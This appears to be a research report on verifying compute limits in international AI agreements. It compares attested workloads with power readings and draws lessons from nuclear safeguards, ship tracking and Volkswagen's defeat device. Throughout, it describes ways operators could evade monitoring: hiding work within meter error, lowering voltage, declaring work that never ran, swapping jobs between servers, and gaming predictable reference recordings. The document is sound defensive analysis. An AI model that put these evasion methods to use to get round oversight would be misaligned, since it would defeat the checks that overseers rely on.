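Converting power into computing adds more uncertainty, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site's power will rise by about 1.7 times by late 2028, while its computing capacity rises by 4.5 times.

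Remote estimates are therefore too rough to reveal a hidden job, but they can expose a large error in a declared capacity. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that when Musk announced the site had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI's satellite analysis found only about 350 MW of cooling. The site has since grown, so such a comparison is valid only for the date of the image.

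The method also works only if someone has found the site and its cooling is visible. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says one of them can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because an operator could spread one training run over many smaller sites.

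## Experience in fields that already compare declarations with measurements

Almost all the evidence on AI computing so far comes from laboratories and simulations. Nuclear inspectors, fisheries researchers and vehicle regulators have compared declarations with measurements in practice, and some of the parties they checked were cheating. The IAEA, which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has the longest record. It made its first field inspection in 1962.

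### How inspectors account for plutonium

The operator of a nuclear plant records all the material that enters and leaves. About once a year, it also measures what is actually there. The gap between the records and the measured stock is called *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant handles only whole items, such as fuel rods in sealed assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, MUF is rarely zero even if nobody has taken anything, because each of the four terms contains measurement error. MUF can also be negative, meaning the plant seems to have gained material.

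Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its uncertainty, σMUF, the standard deviation they would expect from measurement error alone. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists the uncertainty that different kinds of plant should be able to achieve: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, and 1% for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

One percent sounds precise, but a large plant handles a lot of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kg as a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finishes with 270 kg. Then

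MUF = 200 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 270 = 30 kg

A gap of 30 kg is nearly four significant quantities, but 1% of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, so a gap of that size is ordinary for an honest plant. If inspectors raised an alarm whenever more than 8 kg seemed to be missing, they would accuse an honest operator in about 46% of years.

To avoid this, the IAEA chooses the false alarm probability before the test and generally sets it low, for example at 1%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the alarm threshold for this plant is 2.33 × 80 kg, or about 186 kg. The theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 1% to 1.3%. For a 95% chance of detection, about 320 kg would have to go missing, which is 40 significant quantities.

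More frequent accounting helps detect sudden losses. The plant would process an average of 667 kg a month, so a 1% error would be 6.7 kg. Inspectors would then have about a 13% chance of detecting the sudden loss of 8 kg, but they would also be running twelve tests a year, each with its own chance of a false alarm. Someone could still take 8 kg over a year by removing two thirds of a kilogram each month. The IAEA adds up MUF over several periods to look for slow losses, but this also adds up any consistent error, such as one from a badly calibrated scale.

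Despite these limits, the IAEA (2014) told its board that accountancy would remain the primary basis for its conclusions about declared material. Seals and cameras supplement the accounts because they can show whether anyone opened a container between measurements.

### Hiding a loss in the error or in the records

The IAEA distinguishes two ways to conceal a theft. In *diversion into MUF* (material unaccounted for), the thief leaves the loss visible in the accounts and hopes that it looks like measurement error. In the other method, false records still list the stolen material as present, so the books balance. Inspectors can detect this only by measuring containers themselves and comparing the results with the operator's figures.

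They usually measure a random sample. If there are N containers and a thief would have to empty D of them to get a significant quantity, the number to measure is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the chance of missing all the empty ones. Suppose a store has 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wanted 8 kg would have to empty four. Inspectors would need to measure 88 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container, 32 for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance. These are the three detection levels that the IAEA commonly uses.

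The thief could instead take 2% from every container. Each would then hold slightly less than declared, but a quick measurement might not detect the difference. The IAEA therefore makes quick measurements of many containers and precise ones of a few.

Both kinds of concealment have close equivalents in computing, where an operator can hide work within the uncertainty of a power reading or overstate the energy its declared jobs use. The IAEA also watches for entries that an operator could adjust to bring material unaccounted for (MUF) to an acceptable level, such as unverified waste and processing losses. A data centre operator could adjust the figures for energy used in cooling or power smoothing in the same way.

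The comparison with plutonium has limits. Plutonium still exists after it is stored or processed, so inspectors can often measure the stock again, and material missing from one place may be somewhere else. A completed computation leaves no such stock to measure. If the verifier's meter was off while the computation ran, nobody can measure its electricity use afterwards.

Nuclear inspectors also measure the controlled material itself, whereas a power meter measures electricity use, which only tends to rise with computing. Even with re-execution and a known clock speed, Kimpson and colleagues' bound for the A100 left room for hidden work equal to about a third of the chip's capacity. This is not directly comparable to a 1% error in a plutonium balance, but it gives some idea of how much less mature compute accounting is. Compute accounting also has no agreed equivalent of the 8 kg, so a verifier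 would not yet know how small a violation it needs to detect.

Economists have a similar problem converting energy use into economic output. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites their use of energy consumption to question China's reported growth figures. An economy can grow without using proportionately more energy, for instance if services grow faster than heavy industry, so a gap between energy growth and reported growth is a reason to ask questions but doesn't measure any exaggeration. Wasil and colleagues likewise expect that rough energy readings may detect only large violations of an AI agreement.

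### Discrepancies, anomalies and the steps that follow

The IAEA defines a *discrepancy* as an inconsistency within the operator's records, between those records and the state's reports, or between either of them and what inspectors observe or seals and cameras show. It does not have to exceed a numerical tolerance.

An *anomaly* is more serious. The term covers signs of possible diversion and any other problem that prevents the IAEA from reaching a conclusion about a state. Possible anomalies include a significant gap in the material balance, refusing access, tampering with equipment, changing a plant's design without reporting it, and failing to follow agreed measurement standards. An operator therefore cannot escape scrutiny by making measurement impossible. The same rule would be easy to apply to computing, where a blocked sensor could otherwise leave the verifier with no discrepancy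 to report.

UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how a case can move from the inspectors to the Security Council. Together with the glossary, it gives roughly this sequence:

1. Inspectors find an inconsistency, and the state gets the first opportunity to explain it.
2. The IAEA sends the state a written account of the inspection, usually within 60 days, which lists any discrepancies and whether the parties have resolved them.
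3. If a discrepancy involves a significant quantity, the inspectors treat it as a possible anomaly and report it to the Director General.
4. If the state's information and explanations are still inadequate, the IAEA can consult the state and request a *special inspection*, which may cover places or records that routine inspections do not.
5. The Board of Governors, made up of member states, can declare that the state must act urgently. It can also find the state in non-compliance.
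6. The board reports non-compliance to the IAEA's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also suspend technical assistance.

The early steps are technical, but the later ones depend on governments. UNIDIR notes that, in practice, the board has discretion over whether to report a case. By 2020, only eight cases of non-compliance had reached the board. None of the eight states had at the time brought into force the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

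According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency must address any anomalies and inconsistencies before it draws its yearly conclusion about a state. An AI verifier would need a comparable process for addressing discrepancies before it reaches a conclusion, with someone authorized to make the final decision.

### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and on 4 May the government declared its nuclear material. It said it had reprocessed used fuel only once, in 1990, and showed inspectors the resulting plutonium and liquid waste. The inspectors took samples of both.

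The composition of plutonium depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and waste from the same batch should be consistent with that composition. By July, the inspectors had found that the samples did not fit the declaration. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) lists two contradictions: the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and the waste could not both have come from the single declared batch.

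This suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, but the samples could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms. The IAEA did not treat the first mismatch as proof of cheating. In a statement on the case, it explained that many reports contain mistakes, which closer investigation usually clears up. Further discussion with North Korea resolved some of the minor inconsistencies, but not the major ones.

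The agency took more samples and asked for operating records and access to two sites it thought might be connected with nuclear waste. Officials visited both briefly in September. One site had nothing to do with nuclear work. At the other, they saw a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building also had an underground floor, which they had not seen.

The IAEA asked to return and take samples. By January 1993, it had also identified a second location to inspect. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. The IAEA replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore other information about where the missing waste might be.

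On 9 February 1993, the Director General requested access to both sites under the special inspection procedure. The board backed the request on 25 February and asked for a further report within a month. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board found the country in non-compliance on 1 April, about seven weeks after the request and nearly nine months after the first inconsistencies.

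A week later, the IAEA repeated that it was ready to resume talks and offered to consider ways to protect any military secrets at the two sites. The Security Council took up the matter on 11 May and, according to a United Nations document, voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. North Korea had still not granted the access the IAEA requested in February.

The technical part of this case is encouraging for combining different kinds of evidence. North Korea could give a plausible account of its plutonium or its waste separately, but both accounts had to fit the same history. A dishonest AI operator would have a similar problem if its logs, the results of re-execution and the power readings all had to agree.

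But the samples still held evidence at least two years after the reprocessing, so inspectors could examine it even though they had not been there at the time. Computing leaves no lasting trace in a power cable, so the verifier would need to have recorded the current as it flowed, or to rely on data that the operator had committed to and could not later change. Sensors also would not have settled the dispute over access. If an operator under an AI agreement refused an inspection, the verifier could report the refusal but would not know what was in the building.

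### The Tokai fuel plant, 1994

In May 1994, the Nuclear Control Institute, an American group opposed to civilian use of plutonium, drew attention to a discrepancy at a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. The gap between the records and the plutonium that the operator could weigh had grown to about 70 kg, or almost nine significant quantities.

The plutonium was in the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which machines and workers handle the material. It had settled there as fine powder since production began in 1988. Engineers call this *hold-up*. The operator had declared it, and the IAEA said it was under safeguards and not missing.

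That answer was reassuring but imprecise, because inspectors had to estimate the hold-up by measuring radiation through the equipment, which is much less accurate than weighing plutonium in a can. A 10% error in measuring 70 kg would be 7 kg, nearly a significant quantity by itself. The explanation could therefore be correct in general while a smaller theft went undetected.

The operator eventually cleaned out the old glove boxes and replaced many of them. Edwin Lyman, a physicist who has studied the case, reports that this cost about $100 million and that by November 1996 the discrepancy had fallen below 10 kg. Getting from a plausible explanation to a fairly good measurement had taken two and a half years.

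A data centre could have a similar innocent discrepancy that grows slowly and has a well-known cause. Ageing fans or a change in cooling, for example, might add a little to the power draw each month. If the verifier accepted the explanation and raised its tolerance, the operator could later hide work within the wider margin. The verifier would do better to measure the cause directly, such as by metering the cooling equipment separately.

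The Tokai operator could open the equipment and recover the plutonium, which removed most of the doubt even years later. An AI operator would have no such option, so an honest one that had kept no records of an unexplained rise in power might never be able to prove its innocence.

### Ships that do not appear on public trackers

Many ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity, position and speed. The system, known as AIS, exists mainly to prevent collisions, but researchers also use it to track fishing and trade. A crew can switch the transponder off or make it broadcast a false position, so its signals are in effect declarations. Radar satellites provide an independent check, because they can detect a large metal hull at night and through cloud.

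Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, published in *Nature*, compared ships' transponder signals with satellite images on a global scale. They used software to find vessels in images from 2017 to 2021, then looked for a transponder signal that matched each one. They found no match for about 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21–30% of transport and energy vessels.

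Public tracking data had suggested that Europe and Asia had similar amounts of fishing, but the satellite images, which included the missing ships, showed far more in Asia. Seguin and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, later found the same kind of gap in the coastal protected areas they studied, where about two thirds of the industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data.

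Most of these vessels may have been doing nothing wrong. International rules require transponders on large cargo ships and on passenger ships, but many fishing vessels are exempt unless their own government requires one. Some governments track their fleets through private systems that researchers cannot see. Signals also get lost in crowded waters, and crews may switch off a transponder to avoid pirates or to keep a good fishing ground secret. Industrial fishing is often legal even in protected areas.

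Suppose that a satellite detects 1,000 fishing vessels without error, that 740 of them have no matching signal, and that 20 of those 740 are the only vessels fishing illegally. An inspector who boarded an unmatched vessel at random would have a 2.7% chance of finding a violation.

A verifier of AI computing would face the same problem if only some operators had to declare their work. If a large data centre had no declaration, its operator might be hiding something, or the data centre might fall outside the rules. Missing reports would be much more informative if every operator above a certain size had to submit them and the verifier kept a list of known technical faults.

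Matching declarations to measurements is easier for ships than for AI computing. A transponder and a radar image both give a position, so a researcher can compare them directly, while a verifier of AI computing has to convert electricity into operations. But a radar satellite may pass over the same place only once every several days and can miss much of what a ship does in between, whereas a power meter at a known site can record continuously.

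### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's cars gave different results in the official test and the independent measurement because the company had designed them to recognise the test. Regulators approved cars based partly on laboratory tests, in which a car drives on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. These tests measured, among other things, nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and contribute to smog.

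The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, published in May 2014, Thompson and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them over five routes in California, which included motorways, city streets and hills. One car also made a long trip up the west coast.

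| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the American limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit |

The limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre, and on its worst route the Jetta emitted about 1.5 grams per kilometre. Both Volkswagens met the limit when the researchers had them tested in a laboratory. The BMW was in effect a control, because its results made it unlikely that the instruments or the routes had caused the high readings.

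The study tested only three cars and did not show why the two Volkswagens behaved as they did. Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were the cause, and in December 2014 it recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested repaired cars in May 2015 and found that their emissions on the road were still too high.

The regulators then refused to approve the company's diesel models for 2016 until it could explain the results. On 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the study came out, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a *defeat device*. The US Environmental Protection Agency described the device in a notice of violation on 18 September. It was software that used signals such as steering position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running to detect whether the car was being tested. During a test, it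 turned the emission controls fully on, and in normal driving it made them less effective.

An attestation would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because the cheating was part of the software the company installed in its production cars. A signed hash of that software could have matched the manufacturer's reference value. Someone would have had to review the code, or measure the exhaust when the software did not detect a test. Approved AI software could contain hidden functions in the same way.

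An operator that can predict an attestation challenge can prepare for it. Knowing in advance when a reference recording will be made would be just as useful, because the operator could run undeclared work during it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, adding just 18 windows of undeclared training to the 340 that set the threshold made the monitor miss the best-hidden run completely. Unannounced tests and continuously running sensors leave less opportunity for either kind of preparation.

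Vehicle regulators had an easier task in other respects. The law limited the same gas that the instruments measured. The excess, a factor of 15 to 35, was far too large to blame on measurement error, whereas a hidden AI job might raise a site's power by only a third. Researchers could also obtain a Volkswagen and test it without the company's permission, which they cannot do with an operator's data centre.

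The delay may be the most useful figure for anyone designing AI verification. The regulators had clear road measurements and legal powers, and they could test more cars whenever they wanted. They still needed more than a year, and the threat of a year's lost sales, to get an admission. A large training run can finish in a few months, so a similar delay could outlast the run being checked.

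## Deciding what a disagreement means and what to do

A verifier would do better to agree on a procedure with operators before the first alarm, because designing one afterward may take too long. Nobody appears to have published a complete procedure for AI computing. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence, and several experiments give error rates. The statistical test, table of patterns and order of follow-up steps below are inferences from that work and from ordinary measurement practice.

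### Measuring the gap

The verifier first needs to know how large a gap is compared with the errors it should expect. Let m be the energy the meter recorded, p the energy the declared work should have used, and σm and σp the standard uncertainties of the two figures. If their errors are independent, the discrepancy statistic is

z = (m − p) / √(σm² + σp²)

Suppose the attested work on a cluster should have used 6.0 MWh in a day, with an uncertainty of 0.12 MWh, and the meter reads 6.5 MWh, with an uncertainty of 0.065 MWh. Then

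z = 0.5 / √(0.065² + 0.12²) = 0.5 / 0.136 ≈ 3.7

The gap is 3.7 standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest cluster would show an excess this large about once in 8,000 days.

Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the prediction. A perfect meter would raise z only to 4.2, while halving the prediction's uncertainty would raise it to 5.7. If the verifier could predict the energy only to within 5%, z would be 1.6, and the same reading would look ordinary.

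The formula treats errors as accidental, but the operator controls some of them. Suppose the verifier doesn't know the chips' clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues use an estimate that a lower voltage could cut the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. If that applied to all the energy in the example, the declared work might have needed only 4.0 MWh. The operator could then add 2.0 MWh of hidden work, and z would be zero.

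The verifier should allow for the whole possible range of anything the operator can choose, as Kimpson and colleagues do in their bound, and not just a standard deviation. This lets more hidden work go undetected, so it is worth getting evidence that narrows the range, such as a trustworthy clock reading.

### Rules to settle before the readings arrive

The *tolerance* is the value of z that triggers an investigation. If a verifier tests 1,000 honest clusters every day for unusually high readings, a tolerance of 2 would produce about 23 false alarms a day. A tolerance of 3 would produce one or two a day, and a tolerance of 4 about one a month.

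A higher tolerance also lets an operator hide more computing. With a tolerance of 3, the operator in the example could hide about 0.41 MWh a day, or 7% of the declared energy, and have a 50% chance of going undetected on any one day. A hidden job would have to use about 0.63 MWh to have a 95% chance of triggering an alarm. If the verifier chose the tolerance after seeing the reading, it could make almost any result pass or fail, and the losing side would have good reason to reject the outcome.

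The *time window* matters because errors add up differently. If the cluster uses an extra 0.5 MWh every day for a week, the gap grows to 3.5 MWh. If the errors are random from day to day, z would rise from 3.7 to about 9.7 because they partly cancel. But an error from a badly calibrated meter or a wrong energy estimate grows as fast as the gap, so z would stay at 3.7.

A job that runs for only one day is easier to miss in a weekly total. With consistent errors, its 0.5 MWh would be about half a standard deviation. The verifier may therefore want both daily and weekly tests, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Testing 100 independent windows, each with a 1% false alarm rate, would give a 63% chance of at least one alarm at an honest site.

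*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* compares a counting rule with the running total from the day-long simulations. The counting rule flags a run if too many five-minute windows look like training by a set time. It raised two false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days, but the verifier has to choose the time in advance. The running total needs no fixed end time and caught more of the disguised runs.

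The verifier also needs a rule for *missing data*, or an operator could benefit from a broken meter. The example cluster uses 250 kW on average. If its supply can deliver 400 kW and the meter fails for two hours, the cluster could have used an extra 0.3 MWh, more than twice the combined uncertainty. A cautious verifier would assume maximum power during the gap unless another instrument covered it. Filling the gap with the operator's declared figure would give operators a reason to make meters fail.

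A verifier could likewise repeat a failed attestation challenge within a few minutes and, after an agreed number of failures, treat all the work the chip could have done as unaccounted for.

### Reading the two kinds of evidence together

In the table, "clean" means that the chips returned valid attestations for approved software, and "normal" means that z is within the tolerance.

| Attestation | Power | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation | Next check |
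|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | High | Longer questions from customers, hot weather, power smoothing or an outdated energy estimate | Approved software is running an undeclared job, or the report is a forgery | Re-execute new samples at a known clock speed, and meter the cooling separately |
| Clean | Low | Fewer customers, more efficient software, a lower power limit or a faulty meter | The declared work did not run, the chips are elsewhere, or some power bypasses the meter | Ask for the results of the declared work, count the chips and look for hidden cables |
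| Missing | Normal | A network fault, an expired certificate or a known firmware fault | The operator replaced declared work with other work that draws similar power | Repeat the challenge, run the agreed test for known faults and re-execute work from the missing period |
| Missing | High or low | Maintenance or a fault across the whole site | The operator switched off the reports to run an undeclared job or move chips | Save all records at once and send inspectors |
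| Clean | Normal | The operator is complying | Hidden work fits within the errors, replaces declared work or runs at another site | Continue random re-execution, tests of the monitor and unannounced visits |

A low reading deserves as much attention as a high one. Kimpson and colleagues' test looks only for high readings, because hidden work can only increase energy use. They assume that the declared work ran, and note that a power meter alone cannot confirm this.

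An operator can conceal an undeclared job's energy use by also declaring work that did not run. For example, it could declare 6.0 MWh of work, do only 5.0 MWh of it and use the other 1.0 MWh on the undeclared job. The meter reading would match the declaration. Re-execution might expose the false records. If a sixth of the records are false, and every check of a false record reveals it, 17 random samples give the verifier a 95% chance of finding one.

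Baker and colleagues describe a less obvious way for hidden work to fit a normal reading. Two servers might each draw the same power whether they run job A or job B. In a given time, the first can do 100 units of A or 200 of B, and the second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 units of B on the second, but swaps the jobs and completes 200 units of each, so 100 units of each are hidden. The power readings fit the declaration, and every declared result is genuine. The remedy is to require operators to assign jobs to servers efficiently, which an honest operator would want to do anyway.

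What a pattern means also depends on how many chips it involves. A hardware fault is the most likely cause when one chip in 10,000 fails to return an attestation, but it is an unlikely cause when a whole row of racks stops returning them for the same six hours every night, even if the power looks normal.

### How many alarms would be real

The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of watching one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. If an analyst needed ten minutes to look at each, about 190 analysts would have to be on duty at all times. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm, which is statistically compatible with anything from about 30 to 6,300 alarms an hour across 10,000 chips.

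A verifier could reduce the work by counting how many chips raise an alarm in the same minute. If false alarms were independent, 10,000 chips would produce about 19 a minute, usually give or take four or five. A hidden job on 1,000 chips could produce hundreds in one minute, because the monitor typically responded within seconds. This method would fail if false alarms on different chips were not independent. For example, a software update installed on every chip overnight could set them all off at once.

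When violations are rare, many alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is very low. In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the test detected the most effective disguise 87% of the time over a day, with a target false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 runs are illicit. The test would catch 87 of them, but it would also flag about 100 of the 99,900 honest runs. Only 87 of the 187 alarms, or 47%, would be real.

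| Share of runs that are illicit | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |

Nobody knows which row would apply under a real agreement. The share of illicit runs would depend on the rules, the operators and how likely they thought they were to be caught.

When violations are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than improving detection. If one run in 1,000 is illicit, raising detection from 87% to 100% would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 47% to only 50%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise that chance to 90%. The three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.44%, at which only about 17% of alarms would be real. False alarms at a working site could also cluster, for example if a background job ran for weeks.

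By the same arithmetic, if one run in 1,000 is illicit, a day without an alarm lowers the chance of a violation to about one in 7,700. That is useful evidence, but a verifier watching many thousands of runs should still expect to miss a few violations.

### When a second layer helps

A second, independent test can turn a doubtful alarm into fairly strong evidence of a violation. Suppose an alarm has a 47% chance of being real, and the second test catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. If this test also raises an alarm, the chance of a violation rises to almost 99%. The second alarm adds little if both have the same innocent cause, such as a batch of questions that makes the power rise and fall as it does in training.

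Independence matters just as much for missed violations. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give the example of two mechanisms that an operator could evade with probabilities of 20% and 5%. If the mechanisms fail independently, the chance of evading both is

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

or 1%. If every method that defeats the stronger mechanism also defeats the weaker one, the chance is 5%, and the weaker mechanism adds no protection. A partial overlap can also do a lot of damage. If 3% of attempts exploit a flaw that the two mechanisms share, the overall chance of evasion is at least 3%, three times the figure for independent mechanisms.

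In a system that combines attestations with power readings, shared causes of failure could include:

- a false declaration, which the verifier uses both to choose the software it expects and to predict the energy
- a stolen key or a flaw in the firmware, which could falsify both attestations and signed telemetry
- a corrupted computer that analyses the evidence from both layers
- a hidden power cable, which would bypass every meter on the normal supply
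- a power cut that stops the sensors and the attestation service together
- a bribed inspector who has access to both the meters and the chips

Repeated tests by the same instrument can also fail together. In the simulations, 13% of runs with the most effective disguise escaped detection for a day. Most of those runs would have continued to escape, so multiplying 13% by itself, which gives less than 2%, would underestimate the share that would escape for two days.

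Harack and colleagues also describe mechanisms that protect each other. For example, a verifier could monitor chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody gets a chance to extract their keys. This makes the attestations more reliable, but it doesn't add a second independent layer, because an operator that got past the monitoring could then attack the keys.

The verifier also has to decide how to combine the alarms. If it investigates whenever either layer raises one, it misses fewer violations but gets false alarms from both. Waiting for both reduces false alarms but misses more violations. If two independent mechanisms catch 80% and 95% of violations, both will raise an alarm for only 76% of them. A reasonable compromise would be to start inexpensive checks after one alarm and reserve intrusive ones for when a second kind of evidence agrees.

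### What to do after an alarm

Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar progression for enforcing American controls on chip exports. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, would use cheap, continuous checks of chip location first, and send inspectors when those checks show something odd. For a gap between attested work and measured power, the steps could be:

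1. **Preserve the records.** Both sides save the meter readings, attestations, job logs and network-tap records, along with the data needed to repeat the work. This has to happen quickly if operators normally keep customers' messages for only a few days. An operator worried about secrets could first hand over hashes and reveal the data later. Harack and colleagues warn that such a commitment could itself contain a lie, so the verifier should ask to see random parts of it.

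2. **Check clocks and calibration.** A wrong clock can create a gap where none exists. If a cluster's power rises from 100 to 400 kW at midnight and the meter's clock is an hour out, 0.3 MWh ends up in the wrong day. The verifier should compare the meter with a trusted instrument, repeat its own calculation and run a positive control.

3. **Hear the operator.** The operator should give a specific explanation that the verifier can test. If it blames the cooling, for example, the cooling equipment should have used about 0.5 MWh more than usual on the day in question. It should commit to this explanation before it sees all the verifier's data, since otherwise it could tailor its story to fit.

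4. **Re-execute.** The verifier repeats new samples of work from the disputed hours and measures their energy at the clock speed the operator used. If the work really needs 6.5 MWh, the prediction was wrong and the gap disappears. If the samples confirm 6.0 MWh, the verifier can rule out one major innocent explanation.

5. **Install a second meter.** It should come from a different supplier and sit at a different point, preferably closer to the chips. If the two meters disagree, at least one is faulty or some equipment between them explains the gap. The second meter cannot recover energy data from before its installation. If the gap vanishes once it arrives, the cause may have been a temporary fault or a hidden job that the operator has since stopped.

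6. **Inspect.** Inspectors count chips, look for hidden cables and generators, and check the seals. They also speak to staff and, if the agreement allows it, review the code.

7. **Report.** The verifier records the size of the gap, the tolerance, the results of each check and any refusal to cooperate. It sends the report to whoever has the authority to decide, and it also publishes or archives cases that turned out to be innocent, so that later investigators can recognise the same fault.

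The agreement should set a deadline for each step, perhaps hours for the first two, days for the operator's answer and a few weeks for the rest. Baker and colleagues don't suggest deadlines. Monitoring should continue throughout. If the operator blocks a check, the verifier could move straight to its report.

Inspectors can be deceived too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, to stand in for machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

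Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identities of the people they meet, examine the labels for tampering and test that the machines work. Attestations and power readings could help with the last of these checks. An empty server can't sign a fresh challenge, and it won't draw the power of a working one when the inspector gives it a heavy job. To rule out a reply from a chip elsewhere, the inspector could disconnect the server from the outside network and send the challenge locally.

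Video inspections cost less than visits, but they are easier to stage, and AI can now produce a fake video feed. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking operators to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice. This would be a strong test of whether an operator still has its chips, but it would not show what the chips had been computing.

### When the evidence stays ambiguous

In an appendix on ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues set out five kinds of response, each generally more severe than the one before.

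The mildest response to a disagreement is to ask for clarification. Studies of arms control have been cited in support of a permanent commission of experts from both sides, which could deal with misunderstandings and technical problems before they became political disputes.

The verifier then investigates the site, activity or people in question more closely. It might take more random samples, interview more staff or assign more analysts. This would be too expensive everywhere, but it could resolve part of the uncertainty about one site. The cost also gives operators a reason to keep accurate records.

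The verifier could then use methods that reveal more of the operator's secrets. A test that normally returns only yes or no might return several kilobytes of detail. The two sides could also let people examine the declarations, starting with the operator's own employees and ending, if necessary, with the verifier reading the code. Even a few kilobytes might reveal a valuable algorithm, so an operator could reasonably resist these methods.

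In an extreme case, the verifier could require the operator to switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would ensure that no violation continued on the declared chips, but it could be very expensive for the operator. If an alarm has only a 47% chance of being real, a shutdown would affect an innocent operator more often than a guilty one. A shutdown makes more sense after two independent kinds of evidence agree, or when the suspected work could cause serious harm within days.

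The last option is to impose a partial penalty, or a full penalty with some probability. This is meant to deter an operator from splitting one large violation into many small, ambiguous ones.

### Whether an unresolved case is a violation

Sometimes the verifier will complete every step and still not know what caused the discrepancy. It could then treat the discrepancy as a violation, or treat the operator as compliant until someone proves otherwise.

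The main argument for treating an unexplained gap as a violation is that the operator controls most of the missing evidence. If the gap had no consequences, a cheating operator could lose its logs and offer one vague explanation after another until the hidden job finished. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation when an operator refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. Harack and colleagues similarly expect that other states might see refusal of a reasonable test as a sign of non-compliance.

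An operator can cooperate fully and still be unable to explain a reading. Its meter may have had a temporary fault, or the energy estimate may have contained an error that nobody has found. If a verifier tested thousands of honest clusters every day, it would find such cases regularly. Punishing operators for every one would make the agreement unattractive to those that follow it.

An operator's refusal of a test is also ambiguous. Harack and colleagues assume that an operator can reject a test that would expose important secrets. The verifier may struggle to show that its test is reasonable without revealing how it works, which could help a dishonest operator pass it. So each side can have a legitimate reason to withhold what the other wants. A neutral expert who sees both the test and the objection might settle some of these disputes, if both sides could agree on one.

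It seems best to judge whether an operator met its duties separately from any unexplained gap between the attestations and the measurements. An agreement could require operators to keep certain records, leave the meters alone and admit inspectors by a deadline. Breaking any of these rules would be a violation whatever the chips had been doing. If an operator met all its duties and the gap remained, the verifier could record the case as unresolved, monitor the site more closely and apply at most a partial penalty.

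How much doubt to accept is a political choice. Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, and that states could tighten or relax many of the checks on AI hardware to reach the certainty they want. Mistakes are especially serious in an agreement between rival states, the setting Cankaya's design addresses. A wrong accusation could end the agreement, and a missed violation could give one side a lasting advantage.

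Suppose each unresolved discrepancy carries a partial penalty equal to 20% of the full one. An honest operator that faces one test a day, with a 0.1% false alarm rate, would have about 0.37 false alarms a year. Even if it could explain none of them, it would incur an average of about 7% of the full penalty a year, while an operator that relied on ambiguity to excuse five discrepancies would incur all of it. But a recurring harmless fault could bring an honest operator to five discrepancies just as quickly, so alarms with the same apparent cause should count only once until the verifier has investigated that cause.
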